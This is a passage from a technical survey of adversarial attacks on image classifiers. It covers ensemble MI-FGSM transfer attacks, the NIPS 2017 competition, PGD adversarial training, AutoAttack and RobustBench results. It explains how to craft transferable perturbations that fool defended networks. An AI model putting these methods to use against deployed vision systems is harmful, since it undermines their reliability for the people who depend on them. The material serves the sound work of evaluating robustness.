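l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x),

with weights that add up to 1. They apply softmax and cross-entropy to the fused logits and run MI-FGSM on the resulting loss, as if it came from a single network. The alternatives are to average the networks' predicted probabilities or their separate losses.

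They compared the three methods on four ordinary ImageNet networks, attacking three together and testing the images on the fourth. With MI-FGSM, ε = 16/255 and ten steps, the success rates on the held-out network were:

| Held-out network | Logits | Predictions | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
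| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Fusing logits also gave the best transfer with FGSM and I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues' explanation is that logits preserve the logarithmic relationships between probabilities, so the fused output keeps more detail from each network. A two-label example suggests a more concrete reason. Suppose that the correct label leads by 7 logits on network A, which is still very confident, and trails by 5 on network B, which the attack has already fooled. The gradient of the combined loss gives each network a certain weight, which depends on what the attacker averages:

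| Quantity averaged | Weight of A : weight of B |
|---|---|
| Losses | 1 : 1,090 |
| Predictions | 1 : 7 |
| Logits | 1 : 1 |

Suppose an attacker averages the losses of two networks, A and B, and only A still confidently predicts the correct class. A's loss is almost flat, so B's loss determines nearly the whole step, even though A is the network that still needs to be fooled. Fusing the logits instead gives both networks the same weight, however confident each is.

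The order of the other two methods can reverse in a targeted attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on the 2017 contest that Dong and colleagues won, describes the FatFingers team's finding that averaging losses worked better than averaging predictions for targeted attacks. This fits the same arithmetic, because the attacker now lowers the loss for a target label. That loss is steepest on the networks that do not yet give the label, so averaging losses concentrates the step on those networks.

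### MI-FGSM against the ensemble-trained networks

In their main test, Dong and colleagues used four ordinary networks and the three ensemble-trained networks from Tramèr and colleagues. They held out one ensemble-trained network at a time and attacked the other six with fused logits, taking 20 steps at ε = 16/255. The table compares the results with the best rate from any single ordinary source, where the iterative attacks took ten steps.

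| Attack | Source | v3-ens3 | v3-ens4 | IncRes-ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | best single network | 14.6% | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| FGSM | six networks | 15.4% | 15.0% | 6.4% |
| I-FGSM | best single network | 9.3% | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| I-FGSM | six networks | 18.6% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| MI-FGSM | best single network | 26.1% | 21.7% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | six networks | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |

Adding more source networks barely improved FGSM's success rate, which may be why Tramèr and colleagues gained nothing from attacking several networks together. The extra networks helped the iterative attacks much more, and MI-FGSM succeeded at least twice as often as I-FGSM on each target. With an ℓ2 limit large enough to contain the ℓ∞ box, the momentum attack succeeded 56% to 67% of the time.

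These results are consistent with the theorem, but they show that its condition can fail without any increase in ε. The training attacks took one step on one network at a time. An attacker who takes 20 steps with momentum on six networks can produce much stronger adversarial images within the same ε limit, so low error under the training attacks was a poor guide to error under this stronger attack.

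The search method matters even when the source model was used in the target's training. Inception v3 was one of the fixed networks used to train all three targets. (Dong and colleagues probably used the same publicly released weights, though they don't say so.) With Inception v3 as the only source, FGSM fooled v3-ens4 on 10.9% of images and MI-FGSM on 15.2%. On IncRes-ens, the rates were 4.8% and 7.8%. These gains are small, so most of the attack's final strength came from combining sources.

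Two of the six sources were themselves ensemble-trained. When v3-ens3 was the target, the attacker therefore had the gradients of v3-ens4, a network with the same architecture, nearly the same training method and two of the same fixed networks. This was a realistic threat in 2017, because these networks were public, but a stronger one than an attacker with only ordinary networks. The six-source test also changed the number of sources, their training and the number of steps all at once, so it doesn't isolate how much the ensemble-trained sources contributed.

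A smaller experiment in the competition report suggests that they were not essential. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose defence came fourth, used a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on seven ordinary networks at once, again changing pixels by at most 16. v3-ens3 misclassified 38.1% of the resulting images and IncRes-ens 23.8%, close to Dong and colleagues' figures. But he seems to have used only 160 images, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/160, and the errors include any images that the networks would have misclassified without the attack.

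### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised the competition in three tracks, for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Participants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret ImageNet-style images. They drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 (out of 255) for each batch of 100 images. An attack had 500 seconds per batch and could not query the defences. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

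Dong and colleagues' untargeted attack ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on the combined logits of eight networks, including all three ensemble-trained ones. It fooled the defences on 78.2% of images on average, compared with 34.6% for the FGSM baseline, but its lowest rate against any single defence was 13.6%. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang's attack, averaged 77.7%, with a lowest rate of 34.1%.

Huang's attack also shows that methods other than momentum could improve transfer. He used an iterated form of FGSM on several networks, averaging gradients over small random distortions of the image. At ε = 16/255, it fooled v3-ens3 on 62.8% of images and v3-ens4 on 58.1%, though neither was among the source networks. Both rates are well above Dong and colleagues', although the sources and images differed. Huang chose images that Inception v3 had classified correctly, so his target networks may have mislabelled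 some of them before the attack. Attackers could thus exceed the 2017 MI-FGSM rates even at the time.

The competition tested IncRes-ens harder than its designers had. In the first development round it ranked first of 70 defences, with 95.3% accuracy averaged over all attacks and images. Tramèr and colleagues then released its weights. Kurakin and colleagues report that the same network, used as a baseline in the final round, averaged 77.3% and scored only 1.9% against the attack that worked best on it. Some attacks, including the winning one, now used the network's gradients, so the drop is partly due to white-box attacks. Better attacks and new images may explain the rest.

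Defences built on IncRes-ens did better. The team with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the network, and scored 87.2% on average and 53.6% at worst. The winning defence, a network that Dong, Liao and teammates trained to remove adversarial noise, averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against its most effective attacker. Average accuracy over many mostly weak attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will do against the strongest.

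The momentum attack won the targeted track with a score of 40.2%. The winning team reported that its targeted images did not transfer at all between networks, so it attacked several widely used public networks directly, with an altered update that allowed steps of different sizes. If many defenders had built on those same networks, as seems likely, much of the score came from nearly white-box attacks.

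### Transfer to PGD-trained networks

Ensemble training protects a network against adversarial images computed on other networks, but not against those computed from its own gradients. PGD training behaves differently. Mądry and colleagues computed seven-step PGD images with ε = 8 on one CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another, independently trained network. The networks below all have the same wide architecture. On unchanged images, the ordinary network was 95.2% accurate and the PGD-trained one 87.3%.

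| Training of the source | Accuracy of ordinary target | Accuracy of PGD-trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| On FGSM images | 51.3% | 86.3% |
| On PGD images | 79.7% | 64.2% |

Adversarial images made on an ordinary network greatly reduced the accuracy of another ordinary network, but lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only slightly more than one percentage point. Images from a second PGD-trained network were much more effective, lowering its accuracy to 64.2%. The same attack was most effective in the white-box setting, where it used the target's own gradients and lowered accuracy to 50.0%. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network kept 95.7% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack when the images came from an independently trained copy, and 89.3% when they came from the network itself.

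These networks do not appear to be robust only to attacks computed from their own gradients, since attacks computed from other networks were weaker each time. The choice of source network also affects the result of a transfer test considerably. On CIFAR-10, an evaluator who used only ordinarily trained sources would have measured 86% robust accuracy, although the network's true robust accuracy was at most the 45.8% measured under the 20-step white-box attack. Mądry and colleagues did not test MI-FGSM, so their results do not show how much momentum would have strengthened the transfer attacks.

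### Adversarially trained networks as sources

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), a larger study, again found that adversarially trained networks are the best sources for attacks on other adversarially trained networks. The researchers assembled 36 ImageNet architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They tested transfer on a subset, using eight small networks as sources and sixteen larger ones as targets. Half of the sources and half of the targets were adversarially trained.

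For the defended versions they used "free" adversarial training, a cheaper relative of PGD training. The training program reuses each batch several times (four in this study), and each backward pass updates both the changes to the images and the weights. The attack was MIG, which keeps MI-FGSM's running sum but replaces the gradient at the current image. It averages gradients along a line from a black image to the current one, then multiplies the average by the pixel values. With ε = 16 and 2,000 images, the average accuracies were:

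| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

On defended targets, images from the adversarially trained source lowered accuracy more than images from the ordinary version of the same network in all 32 combinations of architectures, and the difference was large. On ordinary targets, they lowered accuracy more in 27 of 32. The exceptions were mostly pairs of closely related networks. For example, DenseNet-201's accuracy fell to 8.5% on images from an ordinary DenseNet-121, its smaller relative, but only to 12.0% on images from the adversarially trained version.

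The defended networks in this study were only lightly robust. They had trained with ε = 2, an eighth of the budget in the transfer test, and none of the 36 kept more than 13% accuracy under white-box PGD at ε = 5. Their drop to 13.2% accuracy at ε = 16 is therefore little evidence of how a network handles attacks of the size it trained on. It is more useful to compare that figure with their 48.1% accuracy on attack images from ordinary source models, which made the networks look fairly robust at ε = 16 even though they were nearly defenceless against white-box PGD at ε = 5.

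In both studies, defended sources work best against defended targets, but the results differ for ordinary targets. In Mądry and colleagues' test, the ordinary network's accuracy was 79.7% on images from a PGD-trained source and 0.0% on images from an ordinary source. The perturbation budgets may explain the difference between the studies. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network correctly classified about half of the images made to attack it at ε = 8, and a copy used as a source probably did much the same, so many of the transferred images had not fooled even the source. Networks trained with ε = 2 can offer little resistance to attacks at ε = 16, so an attacker can make large changes that fool the source and perhaps other networks too. Testing this explanation would require varying the training budget while keeping the attack fixed.

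Awad and colleagues attribute the greater transfer to the features the networks rely on. They mapped which pixels contributed most to a prediction. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Separately trained networks are more likely to share the first kind of feature, so a change that disrupts it should fool more of them. This would also explain why images from ordinary sources do little to defended networks, which may rely less on fine texture. But the maps are only illustrations, and Awad and colleagues did not alter the features to see whether transfer changed. A smoother loss surface in the defended source could also increase transfer, because the attack would have fewer narrow peaks to settle on.

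Some adversarially trained networks, such as the one-step Inception v3, are poor sources of attack images for use against other models. In Berdibekov's experiment, images from four networks with one-step or ensemble adversarial training fooled an ordinary Inception v4 21.9% of the time, compared with 80.6% for images from seven ordinary networks. Masked gradients are a likely cause.

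## Models trained against PGD, tested with other attacks of the same size

Networks trained on one-step attacks often fail completely under PGD, but those trained on PGD images do much better when the attack changes. Within the same ℓ∞ box, the strongest known attacks typically lower the measured accuracy of PGD-trained networks by one to four percentage points more than PGD does. Most of this additional drop comes from searching for each wrong label separately, and very little comes from momentum.

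### Training on the images that PGD finds

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8 as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Start each image at a random point in its box and take seven PGD steps of size 2, with the weights fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the changed images, using their correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small distance against this gradient.
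5. Draw the next batch and run the attack again on the updated weights.

Line 3 treats each changed image as fixed, although the worst image in the box can change with the weights. Danskin's theorem explains why training can ignore this. If the attack has found the worst image, a tiny change in the weights changes the worst-case loss and the loss on that image by almost exactly the same amount. A small step that lowers the loss on the worst image therefore lowers the worst-case loss too.

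The theorem assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the weights and that the attack finds the true maximum. Neither assumption holds exactly. Common network components such as ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, put kinks in the loss, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training practically never lands on one. The failure of the second assumption is more serious, because PGD finds only local maxima.

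Suppose a box contains two harmful images, A and B, and the network has a single weight θ, currently 0. The loss is 5 − 2θ on A and 4 + θ on B. Training on A, the worse image, raises θ and lowers the worst-case loss. If the attack finds only B, training lowers θ instead. At θ = −0.1, the training loss, measured on B, has fallen from 4 to 3.9, but the worst-case loss, on A, has risen from 5 to 5.2.

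Mądry and colleagues respond by applying the theorem to a smaller part of the box where PGD's local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the worst loss in that part. This is correct but proves little. The same reasoning would justify FGSM training if the part contained only the FGSM image, yet FGSM training left their network with 0% accuracy under PGD. So the case for PGD training depends on experiments.

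### Accuracy and network size

Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks this way, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. The table gives their accuracy under white-box attacks with ε = 8. The last attack replaces cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class.

| Attack | Narrow network | Wide network |
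|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| Small random step, then FGSM | 55.9% | 60.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 30 steps, Carlini-Wagner loss | not reported | 46.8% |

The results here show no sign of the masking that affected the one-step Inception v3. A random first step more than doubled that network's error rate, but here it makes FGSM less effective, so the gradient at the original image is useful to an attacker. The Carlini-Wagner loss gives almost the same accuracy as 20-step PGD on cross-entropy.

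The wide network is 4.2 percentage points less accurate under 20 steps of PGD than under the 7 steps used in training. A longer search usually finds more errors on any partly robust network, so this drop alone doesn't show that the network adapted to the 7-step search. An unusually large drop compared with those of other networks would be better evidence.

Widening the layers raised accuracy on clean images by 7.9 points but accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1. Mądry and colleagues attribute the need for larger networks to the shape of the boundary between labels. A robust classifier has to put the whole box around each image, rather than just the image, on the correct side, which may require a much more complicated boundary than an ordinary classifier needs. Their smallest MNIST networks couldn't learn such a boundary and gave every image the same label after PGD training, although they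 were accurate after ordinary training.

A larger MNIST network, with 32 and 64 filters in its two convolutional layers, reached 98.8% accuracy on clean digits after PGD training with ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 94.0% under PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, 92.7% under targeted PGD and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM.

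### The argument that PGD stands for all gradient attacks

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from many random starts end at different images with similar losses. They concluded that other first-order attacks, meaning attacks that use only gradients, are unlikely to find images with much higher losses, so a network that resists PGD should resist them too.

Mądry and colleagues call their argument a conjecture and compare it with cryptography, which usually guarantees security only against attackers with a realistic amount of computing power. Similarly, their argument could hold even if an image with a much higher loss exists, as long as gradient methods can't find it.

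Similar losses could also come from masking. If the gradient is zero everywhere, each run stays at its starting point, so all the runs end with similar, low losses. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues that comes close to this. Seven gradient attacks on the cross-entropy loss, with different step sizes and with or without momentum, all left its accuracy at 78.94%. A combination of other attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

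The cause is rounding. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ_(i≠y) pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ,

where zᵢ is the logit of label i, pᵢ its probability and y the correct label. If the correct logit leads by 200, each wrong label has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The probability of the correct label rounds to 1, so every term of the gradient disappears. Dividing all the logits by 100 reduces the lead to 2 and brings back the gradient without changing any prediction. When Croce and Hein rescaled the logits of Atzmon and colleagues' network in this way, PGD became much more effective.

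Mądry and colleagues' networks did not have this problem. During PGD, the loss rose steadily from the random starts and ended well above its value at random points. This rules out useless gradients, but PGD could still be finding only the lower local maxima of the loss. An attack that uses no gradients provides an independent check. A public version of the CIFAR-10 network classified 53.10% of images correctly under such an attack and 44.56% under a strong gradient attack, so gradients were clearly useful.

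On the public MNIST network, the gradient-free attack was instead the stronger one, lowering accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 89.40% under the gradient attack. The network's first layer may explain this. Mądry and colleagues found that it uses only three of its 32 filters, and that each of the three outputs zero unless a pixel is brighter than some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a pixel at 0.3 has no gradient through that filter, so the gradient doesn't indicate that raising the pixel to 0.6, which the attacker is allowed to do, could help.

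### Momentum and step size

Croce and Hein also tested whether other gradient methods beat ordinary PGD. They ran PGD with and without momentum on 43 networks designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks, using 100 steps, five starts and step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. These are the results for some adversarially trained networks with cross-entropy loss and a step size of ε/4. The last column shows APGD, which changes its step size during the run.

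| Network | PGD | PGD with momentum | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 61.86% | 61.79% | 61.47% |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 56.82% | 56.78% | 56.76% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES), CIFAR-10 | 55.24% | 55.21% | 55.08% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 51.90% | 51.87% | 51.52% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 45.60% | 44.50% | 43.30% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.83% | 44.81% | 44.56% |
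| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.88% | 90.29% | 89.40% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 31.4% | 31.4% | 30.9% |

Adding momentum to the attack barely changes the accuracy of most of these networks. With the DLR loss (described below), Carmon and colleagues' network has 60.88% accuracy without momentum and 60.82% with it. The main exception on CIFAR-10 is Shafahi and colleagues' network, which loses 1.1 points with momentum. Like Awad and colleagues' networks, it was trained with "free" adversarial training. On MNIST, the difference reaches about 1.2 points for some networks.

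This momentum is weaker than MI-FGSM's. The attacker first computes z, the image that an ordinary PGD step would give, and then combines that step with the previous movement:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.75(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁).

The result is then projected onto the box. MI-FGSM adds up gradients before taking the sign, so several old gradients can outweigh the new one and keep a pixel moving in its old direction. In this attack, the previous movement is added after the sign step, with a weight of only a quarter. With a fixed step size, the previous movement can shorten the new one but can't reverse it.

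The two kinds of momentum reach different peaks in the one-pixel example, where the loss has a low peak at v = 3 and a higher one at v = 8. The pixel has just moved by +2 to v = 4, where the slope is negative. MI-FGSM continues to v = 6 and then to the higher peak at v = 8. Croce and Hein's momentum moves the pixel by 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −1, back to the low peak at v = 3. Their comparison is therefore good evidence that smoothing the steps matters little, but weaker evidence about an attack that can cross dips in the loss.

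APGD uses the same momentum but differs from PGD mainly in adjusting its step size during the run, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far.

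With cross-entropy loss, APGD lowered accuracy more than any of the six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks. Average accuracy was 54.00% under APGD, compared with 54.84% under PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4. Some of the networks on which APGD did worse had masked gradients, and PGD with a step size of 2ε worked better on those. Such large steps make the attack partly like a random search, which can help when the gradient is misleading.

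Studies disagree on whether adaptive steps help. Doldo and colleagues found that APGD often performed about as well as fixed-step PGD, and sometimes worse. Their PGD runs could take up to 1,000 steps, so the two studies didn't compare quite the same attacks. Both studies suggest that changing only the gradient search makes little difference on most PGD-trained networks.

### The choice of loss

A higher cross-entropy loss does not always bring the attacker closer to an error. Suppose a classifier has ten labels. If the correct label has a probability of 30% and every other label about 7.8%, the loss is 1.20 and the prediction is correct. If the correct label has 45% and one wrong label has 50%, the loss is 0.80 but the prediction is wrong. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction, and a loss above 2.30 guarantees an error. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

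The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. But it grows in proportion to the logits, so extreme scaling could still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the effect of scale:

DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct logit is 5 and the others are 4 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it unchanged. Using the second-largest logit in the denominator would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, which would give the attacker no direction.

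A targeted version measures the lead over one chosen wrong label t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

The average in the denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant when the target has the third-largest logit. The attacker runs APGD once for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest logits on the original image, and succeeds if any run causes an error.

| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
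|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 61.47% | 60.64% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 56.76% | 55.72% | 53.43% | 53.42% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 51.52% | 52.65% | 49.32% | 49.25% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 30.9% | 32.0% | 27.7% | 27.6% |

The first three columns all use APGD. Switching from cross-entropy to the untargeted DLR loss makes the attack stronger on two of the networks and weaker on the other three, including Mądry and colleagues' network. That network was trained against cross-entropy attacks but resists them slightly less well than it resists the untargeted DLR attack, so it isn't specialised to its training loss.

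Trying nine target labels lowers the accuracy of every network in the table, by up to 4.3 points, probably because an untargeted search settles early on the wrong label that looks closest, even though another might be easier to reach inside the box. The targeted attack also computes 900 gradients per image rather than 500, but on these networks more random starts would probably have helped less than new targets.

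PGD therefore can't fully stand in for all gradient attacks. On PGD-trained networks, other gradient searches rarely find a much higher cross-entropy loss, as Mądry and colleagues expected. But this loss is only a proxy for misclassification, so a search for a particular wrong label can succeed where a search for high cross-entropy fails.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for individual networks:

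- APGD with cross-entropy loss runs once, for 100 steps.
- APGD with targeted DLR loss runs for 100 steps on each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB, also with nine target labels, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries, using only the network's outputs. It proposes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring it closer to an error.

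An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks. Using several attacks helps because the best one varies widely. On one network, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for APGD with targeted DLR. Even when two attacks leave the same accuracy, they may succeed on different images, in which case using both finds more errors than using either alone.

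AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Two networks with mathematical certificates show that this bound can be close to the true value. One MNIST network has 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its certificate proves that no attack within the box can push it below 93.32%. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network trained by the same method with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a certified minimum of 32.24%. Both networks were trained to be certifiable, which may make them easier to test, so the bound could be looser for PGD-trained networks.

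Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is only 0.8 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under ordinary PGD with cross-entropy. White-box MI-FGSM at the same ε could lower accuracy much further only by finding adversarial images that all four parts of AutoAttack miss. That is possible, but these results give no evidence that many such images exist.

### Weak tests and specialised models

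Croce and Hein tested 49 networks with AutoAttack and compared their accuracy with what the original papers claimed. Accuracy was lower than claimed for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and more than 30 for eight. A large drop can mean that the original researchers tested their defence badly, or that the defence resists one kind of attack and fails against another. Comparing results from the individual attacks helps to distinguish these cases. All the networks below classify CIFAR-10 images.

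| Defence | Original claim | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation (Chan and colleagues) | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Restricted hidden space (Mustafa and colleagues) | 32.3% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 33.9% | 0.3% |
| Feature scattering (Zhang and Wang) | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
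| Bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang) | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao and colleagues) | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The second and third defences seemed more robust than they were because the original tests were weak. APGD with ordinary cross-entropy removes most of their claimed robustness, so resistance to a particular loss isn't needed to explain the original results. On Mustafa and colleagues' network, the result also depends heavily on the step size. Plain PGD left 17.0% accuracy with steps of ε/10 but only 4.4% with steps of 2ε.

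Feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training have even higher accuracy under cross-entropy attacks than originally claimed, so a more careful test with the same loss would have found little wrong. Changing the loss and adding target labels lowers their accuracy by 27 and 40 points. This suggests specialisation to the loss but doesn't quite prove it, because both defences create their training images in their own way, so cross-entropy APGD is not exactly their training attack.

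The k-winners-take-all network hinders gradient attacks in general. Its activation function makes the output jump as the image changes, so the gradient at one point may be useless even a short distance away. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy the most. With more queries and restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

Masking doesn't necessarily mean that researchers overstated a result. Atzmon and colleagues claimed 43.17% accuracy under attack for their network, only three points above its accuracy under AutoAttack, although cross-entropy attacks left its accuracy near 79%. They must have used a more suitable attack in their own test.

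The drop from the originally reported accuracy is also a poor measure of specialisation. Rice and colleagues reported 28.1% accuracy under attack for a CIFAR-100 network, but its accuracy was only 18.95% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein's own runs of ordinary PGD gave 20.57%, so most of the nine-point drop did not come from changing the type of attack.

Maximising cross-entropy can still be the right goal against the few defences that add randomness to the network's computation. With these networks, an image that barely crosses a decision boundary on one run may cross back on the next. Maximising cross-entropy pushes the correct label's probability down further, which makes the error more likely to persist. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step when attacking these networks. Cross-entropy was the best single loss, and AutoAttack brought accuracy more than 10 points below the claimed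 figure in seven of nine cases.

Accuracy drops much less between PGD and AutoAttack for networks with standard forms of adversarial training. Compared with plain PGD at a step size of ε/4, the drop is 0.8 points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 2.3 for Carmon and colleagues', 3.4 for Rice and colleagues' and 4.1 for Shafahi and colleagues'. High accuracy under PGD is therefore fairly good evidence that a PGD-trained network is robust, but it is no guarantee for a network with an unfamiliar defence, which may keep more than 60% accuracy under PGD and lose half of that when the attack uses a different loss function.

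### Robust overfitting

A PGD-trained network can also become less robust during training even though the attack stays the same. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found that accuracy under PGD on test images peaked partway through training, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate. It then fell because the network was fitting its particular training images rather than learning features that would make it robust on new ones.

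A common remedy is to keep the version of the network with the best robust accuracy on validation images, as Pan and Yao did. Training with a different attack would not address this problem, because the network does worse on new images even under the attack it trained on. More training images can help, and the best current networks use millions of them.

### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench ranks networks by their best known robust accuracy, which accounts for any attack that has beaten AutoAttack. In April 2026, the highest CIFAR-10 figure at ε = 8/255 was 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The leading network is very large and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Smaller networks score much lower. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports 46.95% under AutoAttack for a small ResNet trained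 with ten-step PGD. At ε = 16/255, the figure is 22.29%.

One network scored higher than the leader under AutoAttack, but an attack tailored to that network then lowered its accuracy below the leader's. The table shows this case and two similar ones. In each case, the original network is paired with a later version that has an added component.

| Network | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
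| Leading network | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| The same with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features and appears to improve robustness by about one or two points under AutoAttack. However, when an attacker computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the added operation, both networks are less robust than they were without MeanSparse. The neural ODE block raises accuracy under AutoAttack by nearly five points, but adversarial images made for the original network cause errors that the white-box attacks missed. In all three pairs, the network with the added component is more accurate than the original under AutoAttack but less accurate under the best known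 attack.

Croce and colleagues accept results from such tailored attacks to discourage researchers from designing defences that work only against AutoAttack. For networks without these components, new attacks have barely changed the measured accuracy. According to RobustBench, a newer attack called MALT lowered the leading CIFAR-100 network's accuracy only from 42.67% to 42.66%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 is 62.12%. This network also uses MeanSparse, so the true figure may be lower. The average over 30 ImageNet networks is 46.69%. These results are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the budget is half as large and the classifier must choose among 1,000 labels.

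The gap between PGD and AutoAttack on ImageNet depends on the network. Doldo and colleagues report that fixed-step PGD typically comes within 1% of RobustBench's combined attacks. In Croce and Hein's older test of Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50, the network had 31.4% accuracy under PGD and 27.6% under AutoAttack, a gap of 3.8 points. Different networks and numbers of steps could explain the difference between the two results.

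Robust networks still make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary networks do. Bunzel compared networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 average is approximate because many of the comparisons use a related architecture where no exact match was available. The newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, and better ones may exist elsewhere.

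Even a perfect classifier might not reach 100% on the CIFAR-10 test. Bartoldson (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people some attacked images that had fooled the leading network. The results suggest that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some changes within the ε = 8/255 box alter a small picture so much that its original label no longer fits. The human study was small, so the 90% figure is a rough estimate.

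## Perturbations of a size or kind not seen in training

Most PGD-trained networks lose only a few points of accuracy when the attack changes but the box stays the same. They lose far more when the attacker can make changes outside the box. The min-max objective gives no reason to expect robustness to those changes, because for each image it includes only the largest loss over the changes in the perturbation set S.

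Suppose networks A and B both have a loss of 0.1 whenever one pixel moves by up to 8 brightness levels. Beyond 8 levels, A's loss stays at 0.1 and B's jumps to 6. The objective has the same value for both, so training does not favour A. Any resistance to perturbations outside S is a by-product of training, and only experiments can measure it.

### Larger budgets

A smaller budget than the one used in training poses no new problem, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. If no point in the ε = 8 box around an image fools the network, no point in the ε = 4 box does either. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with a range of budgets on their PGD-trained networks. At smaller budgets, accuracy was at least as high as at the training budget. On MNIST, it fell sharply soon after ε passed the training value of 0.3.

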